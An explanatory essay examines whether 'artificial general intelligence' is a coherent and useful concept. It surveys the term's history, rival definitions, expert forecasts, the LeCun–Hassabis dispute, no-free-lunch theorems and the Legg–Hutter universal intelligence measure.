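# Whether AGI is a useful concept or should be abandoned

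## What AGI means and what abandoning it could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, such as a chess engine, which does one task or a small family of tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all said they intend to build AGI, according to *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

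Beyond that rough sense, researchers disagree about which tasks count, which people to compare the machine with, and whether tasks are the right thing to look at. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that when leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither gave a definition or a test. Some critics have concluded that the concept should be abandoned. But "abandoning AGI" can mean at least four different things, and a good argument for one often doesn't support another.

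### Where the term came from

The ambition to build AGI is much older than the term. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* opens with the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". The term seems to date from 1997, when Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take over in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious. Gubrud worried about them replacing people, because people get tired,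 make mistakes and resist being sent to war, and none of these limits would restrain a fully automated arms industry.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. In an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that the book's provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

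The term "strong AI" was already in use, but Goertzel and Pennachin had two objections to it. Its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines can really have minds. "AGI" also appealed because it recalled the general factor in psychology, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across many mental tests.

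In a 2011 post, Ben Goertzel, who did the most to spread the term "AGI", acknowledged that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Both points are now among the complaints that critics press hardest. Goertzel kept the term because some systems can still be more general than others.

Researchers used the term to set their work apart as well as to describe it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who felt that colleagues were training computers to master single games and losing sight of the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that split the field into people doing meaningful work and everybody else. The discarded book title partly supports her account. In MIRI's interview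 *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel himself conceded that narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense.

### Five families of definition

Definitions of AGI have multiplied since then. It helps to sort them by what each one counts as the achievement.

The most familiar definitions of AGI are based on *task performance*. The "Levels of AGI" scheme from Google DeepMind researchers, for example, grades a system by comparing its results on a wide range of non-physical tasks with those of skilled adults, regardless of how it gets them.

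A second family of definitions is based on *economic substitution*, meaning whether machines can do the work that people are paid for. It includes the best-known definition, from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that needs constant supervision is not "highly autonomous", however clever it is, so it doesn't qualify. The definition doesn't specify what share of work counts as "most". The set of economically valuable tasks is also likely to change as machines make some kinds of work cheap, so the standard may change as developers approach it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

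Other definitions require a *profile of human abilities*. The tester checks the machine on separate faculties, such as memory and reasoning, much as a psychologist would assess a person. A machine that is seriously weak in one faculty does not qualify, even if its average score is high. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a psychometric definition of this kind.

François Chollet, the French computer scientist behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how hard it was to generalise. Performance on familiar tasks counts for little, because a machine could achieve it by memorising.

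The last family defines AGI by its *effect on the world*. METR lists two examples: a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that set the threshold at $100 billion in profits, and a benchmark of 10% growth in world output, associated with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Transformative AI, a related concept, requires a change comparable to the industrial revolution.

The same system can qualify as AGI under one of these families and not under another. A system that had memorised worked examples of every office job might satisfy OpenAI's charter but fail Chollet's test badly. The profit criterion is even stranger, because an ordinary company with a very good narrow product could meet it. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun's essay on the term's history, Apple was only about $3 billion short in 2024.

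Definitions also differ over whether AGI has to be good at what it does. Generality is the breadth of what a system can do or learn, and level is how well it does each thing. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. He quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, as saying "We got AGI when we started to have language". Many people now use the term for something close to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Someone who says AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who says it is still years off may therefore agree about what each system can do and differ only over the definition.

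The meaning of AGI has also drifted somewhat over time. Minsky's machine had to be able to grease a car. Mitchell says that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious how bad robots were at handling ordinary objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Sun also finds that definitions have moved towards what is measurable and achievable. She notes two rival explanations, that the industry has turned to selling products and that companies are narrowing the definition to fit the models they have.

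### What people use the concept for

Whether a concept is any good depends partly on what people want from it, and they ask at least four jobs of this one.

The plainest use of "AGI" is to *describe* systems. DeepMind researchers did this when they classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", meaning it was a little better than an unskilled person at a wide range of tasks.

People also use the concept to *support predictions*. METR provisionally defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, and says it might lead to faster drug discovery, automated hacking, help with biological weapons, and loss of human control. Much of that list follows almost by stipulation from such a strong definition. It is harder to say whether ability in some areas is good evidence of ability in others. If it isn't, forecasters would do better to track hacking and biology separately.

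AGI also serves as a *research goal*. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its charter commits the company to trying to build it. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, argues in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that the goal is so poorly defined that there is no roadmap for reaching it and no reliable way to recognise it.

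Finally, AGI can *trigger a decision*. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep that promise, OpenAI would have had to estimate a rival's odds of reaching AGI, which would have required a fairly firm idea of what counted as AGI.

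The four jobs require very different amounts of precision. A research field can do useful work for decades while pursuing a vaguely defined goal, but two companies whose contract depends on whether AGI exists need an answer that both will accept on a particular day.

### Four proposals that pass as one

With the jobs apart, the proposals to abandon AGI come apart too.

1. *Stop using the word.* This is a change of vocabulary. Someone can switch to "powerful AI" or "human-level AI" and go on believing, building and fearing exactly the same things.
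2. *Stop believing that it names one thing.* This is a claim about minds and machines: there is no single property of general intelligence, only a collection of abilities that may or may not come together. A person who accepts it could still say "AGI" as a loose label.
3. *Stop aiming at it.* This concerns where researchers put their effort and investors their money. It does not require the concept to be confused. One can think AGI perfectly well defined and a terrible thing to build.
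4. *Stop using it as a threshold for action.* On this view laws, contracts and safety pledges should hang on something else, such as a stated level of one dangerous ability. A laboratory could agree and still pursue AGI as its goal.

Probably the most common complaint about AGI is that its definitions vary too much. This is a strong reason to keep the undefined term out of a statute. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that writing one regulation to fit all the definitions is "simply impossible". But it is a much weaker reason to stop pursuing AGI, since a laboratory can pick one definition and work towards that. The danger of AGI may be an excellent reason to stop pursuing it, but anyone who argues this needs the concept to be clear enough to say what the danger is.

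Sun would abandon AGI as a threshold but not as a term. She sees AGI more as a matter of faith, field-building and group membership than as a technical milestone. She calls an all-or-nothing view of it "misleading and counterproductive" because the harms and benefits of AI arrive unevenly, whether or not anyone declares that AGI has been reached. Yet she expects to keep saying "building AGI" because it is good shorthand for a particular outlook. These positions are consistent, since a term can identify a group of people and their hopes without helping a government decide when to act.

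### Who holds which position

Goertzel keeps nearly everything, including the term "AGI", the goal of building it and the idea that generality is real and comes in degrees. Agüera y Arcas agrees that generality is real, but thinks machines have had it for years. The DeepMind researchers would keep the concept but replace its single threshold with a series of levels.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the clearest case of someone giving up only the word "AGI". Sun reports that he finds it too "religious" and "sci-fi" and prefers "powerful AI", while his company works towards automating AI research.

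OpenAI has done nearly the opposite, keeping the word and the goal but dropping commitments that depended on AGI. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the mission in terms of AGI but leaves out the old promise to stop competing and help a rival. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reads the document as a broader shift of emphasis away from AGI. The contract with Microsoft no longer depends on the concept either. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term.

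The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that abilities can trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but for related reasons they are bad at long-term planning. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan also doubts that the mind has a general factor for AI researchers to copy, and thinks intelligence tests mostly reflect the values and conditions of their time.

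The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender make the most sweeping case against AGI. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they call the term vague and say it helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money. They reject the word, the goal, and the spending that both help to justify. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is closer to indifferent. AI models are useful in many ways, he told Science News, and "I don’t think it matters whether or not they’re artificially generally intelligent."

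## Whether AGI is vague, ambiguous or a cluster concept

The complaint that nobody can define AGI conflates several defects, some much more serious than others. A term is *vague* if it has borderline cases that no further fact would settle. It is *ambiguous* if it has several distinct meanings, as "bank" does. A *cluster concept* applies wherever enough features from a list are present, though no single feature is required. A concept is *essentially contested* if competent people keep arguing about it because applying it partly means judging what is valuable.

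### Which defects AGI has

AGI is a vague concept. If it means matching skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, a system that manages 30% of them falls short and one that manages 99% qualifies. For a system somewhere in between, people could agree on everything it can do and still be unable to settle whether it is AGI. Setting a numerical threshold fixes this. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a commercially available system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 90% cutoff is arbitrary, as a voting age is, but it makes clear that a system that manages 89% does not qualify.

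Ambiguity is more serious, because picking a number doesn't help when the definitions measure different things. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) suggests that rival definitions may be answering different questions using the same word. For example, people often treat "human-level" and "human-like" as the same, but a machine could think as well as a person in a very different way, or think in a human way and do it badly.

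Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several definitions of AGI. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on performance. It did not hold under definitions based on a psychometric profile or on learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

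Still, the meanings of AGI are related, unlike those of "bank", so some people prefer to see it as a cluster concept. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that board games, ball games and solitaire have overlapping similarities, like members of a family, but no single shared feature that makes them all games. For AGI, the overlapping features might include breadth, planning, autonomy and quick learning. In May 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said that seven years earlier he would probably have called current models AGI, according to the news site The Decoder. But he thought they still lacked the ability to learn from experience. On a cluster view, there may be no right answer to whether such a system is AGI.

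Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, described a tighter kind of cluster, in which a common cause keeps the features together. Feathers, beaks and hollow bones tend to occur together because birds inherited them from common ancestors, so someone who sees the feathers can predict the beak. A loose family resemblance doesn't support such predictions, so if AGI is only a loose cluster, a system with four of the features may never acquire the fifth. The concept's value for prediction depends largely on which kind of cluster AGI is, and that is an empirical question.

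W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of essentially contested concepts in 1956, with democracy and art among his examples. "Democracy" is a term of praise for something with many parts, such as elections, equality and participation. People who weight the parts differently will reach different verdicts on the same country, however much they learn about it. Aguilera Briones finds several of these properties in "intelligence" and predicts that better evidence about AI systems alone won't end the argument. But he leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular the condition that people who dispute a concept agree on an exemplar of it. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but some people in the AGI dispute deny that it is general.

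Another reason to think that AGI fits Gallie's account only in part is that more facts could settle most disputes over whether a machine is AGI, whereas they may never settle whether a country is truly democratic. A machine that outdid every person at every task, learned faster than anyone and ran companies unaided would satisfy nearly every definition of AGI at once. The exceptions would be definitions that require consciousness or a human-like mechanism.

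### From "no definition" to "no use"

The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, argues that AGI is undefinable and unlikely ever to be a useful concept. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. AGI can't mean a system that does everything. Togelius says that a no-free-lunch theorem rules this out, and nobody knows how to describe the space of all possible problems anyway.
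2. It can't just mean a system that is good at the kind of thinking people are good at. It is unclear what counts as thinking (he asks about falling in love and making a carbonara), how much training or prompting the system may have, and how fast, cheap and good it has to be.
3. It can't mean a system that does, say, 90% of economically important non-physical tasks as well and as cheaply as an average professional. Togelius considers this the most defensible version. But technology keeps changing which tasks are important. Computers took over spellchecking and typesetting long ago, so on a literal reading civilisation has reached AGI several times.
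4. The other definitions ask for things like explanatory knowledge, disobedience, embodiment or consciousness. Many of them are hard to test, and they differ a lot from each other.
5. So AGI has no good definition, and this is a good reason to stop using the term.

The third premise is weaker than it looks. Togelius considers fixing the list of tasks as of January 2025, but objects that AGI would then mean something else next year. The meaning would change only if somebody changed the date. Economists similarly use the prices of a single base year to compare output across decades. The Forecasting Research Institute ties its definition to human performance in 2025, and stipulates answers to several of the questions in the second premise. A fixed list could become outdated, so a system might eventually qualify by mastering jobs that hardly matter any more, but the definition would still mean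 the same thing.

The last step is also doubtful, because plenty of useful words lack a sharp definition. "Tall" has no precise boundary, and it means little without a comparison class, since a tall academic may be a short basketball player. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that, similarly, a claim that something is AGI is undefined until the speaker specifies a range of tasks. Unlike AGI, though, "tall" refers to a single scale, so anyone who finds the word too loose can ask for a height in centimetres. One of the proposals collected in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) needs two scales to describe general intelligence, one for the spread of tasks a system can solve and one for how difficult they are.

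"Species" is a better precedent. Biologists have several definitions, based on interbreeding, ancestry or ecological role, and these can classify the same population differently. The interbreeding test doesn't even apply to organisms that reproduce asexually. The concept is still useful because researchers say which definition they are using when it matters, and because common descent makes species a cluster of Boyd's kind. Knowing an animal's species therefore lets a biologist predict much else about it. Having several definitions of AGI would be just as acceptable if machine abilities clustered in a similar way.

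"Health" is probably the concept most similar to AGI. It has many dimensions and involves values, and a person can have a strong heart and failing kidneys. Health works well as the aim of a hospital, but a doctor deciding on a treatment looks at blood pressure or kidney function, and a drug trial needs a more specific goal than improving "health". Similarly, AGI can work as a research goal but is too broad to use as a trigger for decisions.

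A term can be useful without a sharp definition. Togelius allows for this, and gives separate reasons for dropping "AGI". He calls the term lazy because it lets people avoid stating which capabilities they mean and what those capabilities would affect. He also thinks it misleads, because listeners imagine different things, from autonomous robots to a language model that writes good Python. He adds that it suggests a single event dividing history into before and after, a claim he thinks people should argue for openly rather than build into their terminology. These are better arguments than the lack of a sharp definition. The objection that listeners imagine different things concerns ambiguity, so it would hold even if each meaning were precise.

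### The view from Los Angeles

People seem to argue more about the meaning of AGI as AI improves. This may show only that AI has come close to AGI, not that the concept is breaking down. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered this explanation in June 2026, comparing AGI to the Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a clear enough destination for someone leaving Los Angeles, but it becomes unclear on arrival, because people disagree about which towns belong to it. The boundary was always blurred, but that didn't matter from hundreds of miles away.

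Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, used much the same picture in a 2026 essay to argue for retiring the term. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful, she argues, for contrasting a distant possibility with narrow systems such as spam filters, but today's best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so it no longer identifies a clear target. Irving and Toner can both be right, because a name for a region, such as "the Bay Area", can be coherent and still be a poor direction for someone already there.

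But the comparison assumes that the definitions lie close together relative to the distance from which people view them. Toner explains that this once seemed reasonable because, if AI had improved smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead AI has a jagged profile, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so it can meet some definitions long before others. Goldfeder and colleagues drew a map of the definitions, reproduced by The Decoder, with one axis running from learning to doing and the other from universal tasks to economic ones. The definitions differ in kind as well as degree, though such a map can't show how many years would pass between AI meeting one and meeting another.

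An older survey seems to supply the years. In autumn 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and here the 50% year was 2116. Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility and not adoption. (People often call these dates medians, but they come from averaging the respondents' probability curves.)

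The gap of 69 years is almost three times the wait for the earlier milestone, which was then 24 years off. In Irving's terms, the far side of the Bay Area would be much further from the near side than Los Angeles is. The gap is odd, though, because an occupation is plausibly just a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation, or nearly so.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about real cases may have made people more cautious. Some respondents may also have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not, or may have ignored the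 instruction about adoption. Wording also had a large effect when the milestone stayed the same. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the 50% point for "every task" 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

So the survey shows that researchers gave very different answers to two questions that should have had nearly the same answer, not that two definitions of AGI lie 69 years apart. Gaps of more than 60 years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, when AI was much further from meeting any definition. This is another problem for Irving, because it suggests that AGI wasn't such a clear target from a distance either, at least for people estimating when it would arrive.

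The dates are now mainly of historical interest. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI experts' forecasts over the previous 18 months had been too slow. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods mentions a 2024 round, whose results were still "coming soon" in October 2025. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the existing answers about tasks and occupations, and reports that the median expert gave full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

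In a more recent survey, from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts whether, before 2100, most of its panel would agree that AGI as defined above exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. But a footnote summarises the definition as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar than the definition's 90th percentile.

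Irving's comparison therefore rebuts the bad argument that growing dispute over AGI must mean the concept is incoherent. The comparison's assumption is plausible for definitions based on performance at cognitive work, but not for the whole set of definitions, which includes a profit target and a requirement of consciousness. It is especially plausible for the performance definitions if AI keeps improving quickly and meets them in close succession.

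### Banning the word

Two people have a verbal dispute if they agree about the facts and disagree only about what to call them. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test in which the two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about as part of the original dispute. If they can find one, the dispute was at least partly about something real. If they can't, it was probably verbal, unless the word is one of the few so basic that nothing else can express the issue. When the argument is over what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with two numbered versions, one for each side's definition, and asking what the sides still disagree about.

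A public dispute from December 2025 is a good test case. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because human intelligence is highly specialised. He argued that people are bad at chess, for instance, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect" and said he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis argued that brains are extremely general because, in theory, an architecture like theirs could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

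The argument between LeCun and Hassabis over whether general intelligence exists looks mostly verbal, because they seem to mean different things by "general". LeCun denies that people are free of specialisation in practice. Hassabis says that people can in principle learn anything computable, and he concedes that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. These claims are compatible. LeCun's choice of words fits this reading. In a talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer" and said that Meta preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence", before listing the abilities that such systems need.

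Some of the apparent disagreement about timing also disappears if the word "AGI" is banned. LeCun called people who expect AGI within a year or two "completely delusional", while DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg thought "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028. But Legg meant agents that can handle many human cognitive tasks, while LeCun complains that robots still can't do what any cat can.

A disagreement remains about how to build such systems. Fortune (2026) reported that LeCun told an audience at Davos that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. His new company is trying to build models that learn how the world works from video. In an earlier debate with him, the DeepMind researcher Adam Brown argued that simple next-word prediction, scaled up massively, produces complexity that people perceive as understanding. Both sides can state this disagreement without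 the word "AGI", and experiments can provide evidence about it.

The test has limits. Chalmers notes that a verbal dispute can still matter a great deal when the word appears in a law or contract, because someone has to decide what it covers. In *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control*, a chapter of *Fixing Language* (2018), the philosopher Herman Cappelen objects that the method assumes people control what their words mean. Even if LeCun and Hassabis agreed to say "general-1" and "general-2", newspaper readers would still attach their own meanings to "AGI".

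## Whether a general intelligence is possible at all

LeCun claims that there is no such thing as general intelligence. This is the most serious objection to AGI as a concept, because a clearer definition can fix a vague or ambiguous term but not a term for something impossible. The mathematical support for his claim comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which Togelius also cited against the idea of a system that does everything.

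### No free lunch

The best-known version comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. It concerns methods that search a finite set of points by checking them one at a time, using what they have seen so far to decide where to look next. A problem *f* assigns a value to each point. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂,

Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

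Here *d* is a list of values that a method might get from its first *m* checks, P is the probability that it gets that list, and each sum runs over every possible problem. Across all problems, both methods get any given list equally often, so any score that depends only on the list has the same average for both. A method that beats random search on some problems must therefore lose to it on others.

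A toy case shows why. Suppose there are three boxes, each either empty (0) or holding a coin (1), and the aim is to find a coin in two looks. A *fixed* method opens box 1 and then box 2. A *switching* method opens box 3, and then opens box 2 if box 3 was empty or box 1 if it held a coin. There are eight possible problems:

| Boxes 1, 2, 3 | Fixed method sees | Switching method sees |
|---|---|---|
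| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each method produces each pair of values twice and finds a coin in six of the eight cases. Only the fixed method finds a coin in 100, and only the switching method finds one in 001. No other rule for choosing boxes would find a coin in more than six cases.

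Suppose that whoever fills the boxes always starts from the left, so that only 000, 100, 110 and 111 occur. The fixed method then finds a coin in three cases out of four and the switching method in only two, so they no longer tie. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that when all the problems in a finite set are equally likely, all methods tie if and only if shuffling the points of any problem in the set produces another problem in the set. The left-filled boxes don't meet this condition, because moving the coin in 100 to the middle gives 010, which never occurs. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people care about in practice are unlikely to meet it either. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

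### From the theorem to "no intelligence is general"

The argument against general intelligence goes roughly like this:

1. A general intelligence would do better than other methods across all possible problems.
2. Averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than any other.
3. So there can be no general intelligence.

This argument proves too much, since it also implies that a physicist is no better at solving problems than someone tossing a coin. The first premise is flawed because nearly all "possible problems" are patternless noise, in which past observations have no bearing on what comes next. Nobody needs AGI to be good at those. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes the same reply, arguing that the world is massively structured and that experience contradicts the conclusion that general learning is futile.

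Some evidence beyond common sense supports the reply. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so data full of patterns has low complexity. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) points out that almost none of the possible datasets can be compressed much, while real datasets compress very well. Neural networks also favour simple patterns. This preference helped even when the researchers applied a type of network designed for images to tables of data unrelated to images.

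Wolpert and Macready agreed that nobody faces an even spread of problems in practice. But they pointed out that structure alone doesn't favour any particular method, since all methods tie again when averaged over every possible kind of structure. To do better, a method has to suit the structure the problems actually have. If the boxes filled from the right, for instance, the switching method would win.

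The theorem shows that every successful learner relies on assumptions about the world and that no set of assumptions suits every possible world. This rules out general intelligence only if "general" means good in every possible world.

### LeCun, Hassabis and "superhuman adaptable intelligence"

LeCun and Hassabis disagreed about much the same point in December 2025. LeCun said that people's apparent generality is "simply an illusion", as The Decoder reported. Hassabis acknowledged the no free lunch theorem as a practical constraint, but claimed that brains can in principle learn anything computable. He based this claim on a comparison with Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can run any program, and called brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines". On LeCun's example of chess, Hassabis found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering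 had invented the game at all.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, real people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general because they can't see their own blind spots. On this view, even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

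Hassabis's standard, being able to learn something in principle, is too easy to meet. With unlimited time, memory and data, a program that only tried every possible rule, shortest first, would learn a vast range of patterns, and nobody would call it intelligent. Goldfeder and colleagues apply a standard that is too strict, because most of the problems outside their "tiny sliver" are noise, and an intelligence can be general without solving them.

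LeCun has also made predictions that are hard to reconcile with a flat denial of general intelligence. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online forum discussion, quotes him as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". One commenter noted that this would meet most people's definition of AGI. According to Fortune, Hassabis said at Davos that the large language models of the day were not a path to human-level intelligence, a view LeCun shared.

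Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has it if it can adapt to outdo people at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how fast the system learns new skills. They think a good definition has to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and they find that each existing definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests. Definitions that cover everything computable are not feasible. Definitions in terms of human abilities are not consistent, because human abilities aren't truly general. OpenAI's definition is not assessable, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing.

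Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case against feasibility on energy. They argue that a finite amount of it, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost nothing for each. They present this as a restatement of no free lunch, but it is a separate argument. Wolpert and Macready count only the number of points checked and ignore computing time, so their theorem would hold even with unlimited energy. The energy argument also works only if the tasks have little in common, whereas learning to read helps with thousands of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, but they warn that it can hurt when the tasks compete for a network's capacity. That is a good reason to expect specialized systems to do better in some areas, as AlphaFold did in predicting the shapes of proteins, but not to think that a broad system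 is impossible.

The replacement that Goldfeder and colleagues propose also has some of AGI's problems. One system might learn languages faster and another might learn games faster, so a tester who wants a single measure of learning speed still has to choose tasks and decide how much each one counts. The proposal leaves "utility" undefined, although it determines which tasks beyond human ability matter. The target is also at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI, because a system that could learn to outdo people at everything they do would satisfy nearly every definition based on performance once it had learned. Goldfeder and colleagues object more to the name, and to the idea of a single model that does everything, than to the possibility of such capabilities.

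### A universal measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without choosing a list of tasks at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start from the informal idea of an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
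- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum runs over every computable environment whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.
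- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter point out that the no free lunch theorem doesn't apply to their formula, because it gives simpler environments more weight, on the principle of Occam's razor. They argue that intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated rule fits the series equally well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

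Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher. People might not score especially well either. Legg and Hutter call the human brain "quite specialised" because much of it handles information from the senses, a view close to LeCun's. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer the formula as a definition for practical tests to approximate.

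A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, strictly, on the *reference machine* that runs it. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, so Legg and Hutter concluded that the choice hardly matters. But a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice of machine can overturn the whole ranking.

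Leike and Hutter start with AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They construct an environment that gives full reward forever unless the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, in which case it never gives any reward again. They then choose a new reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it carries almost all the weight in the score, so AIXI's score falls to nearly zero. With a similar construction, using an environment that punishes any departure from a chosen policy, they can make "do nothing" score close to the maximum.

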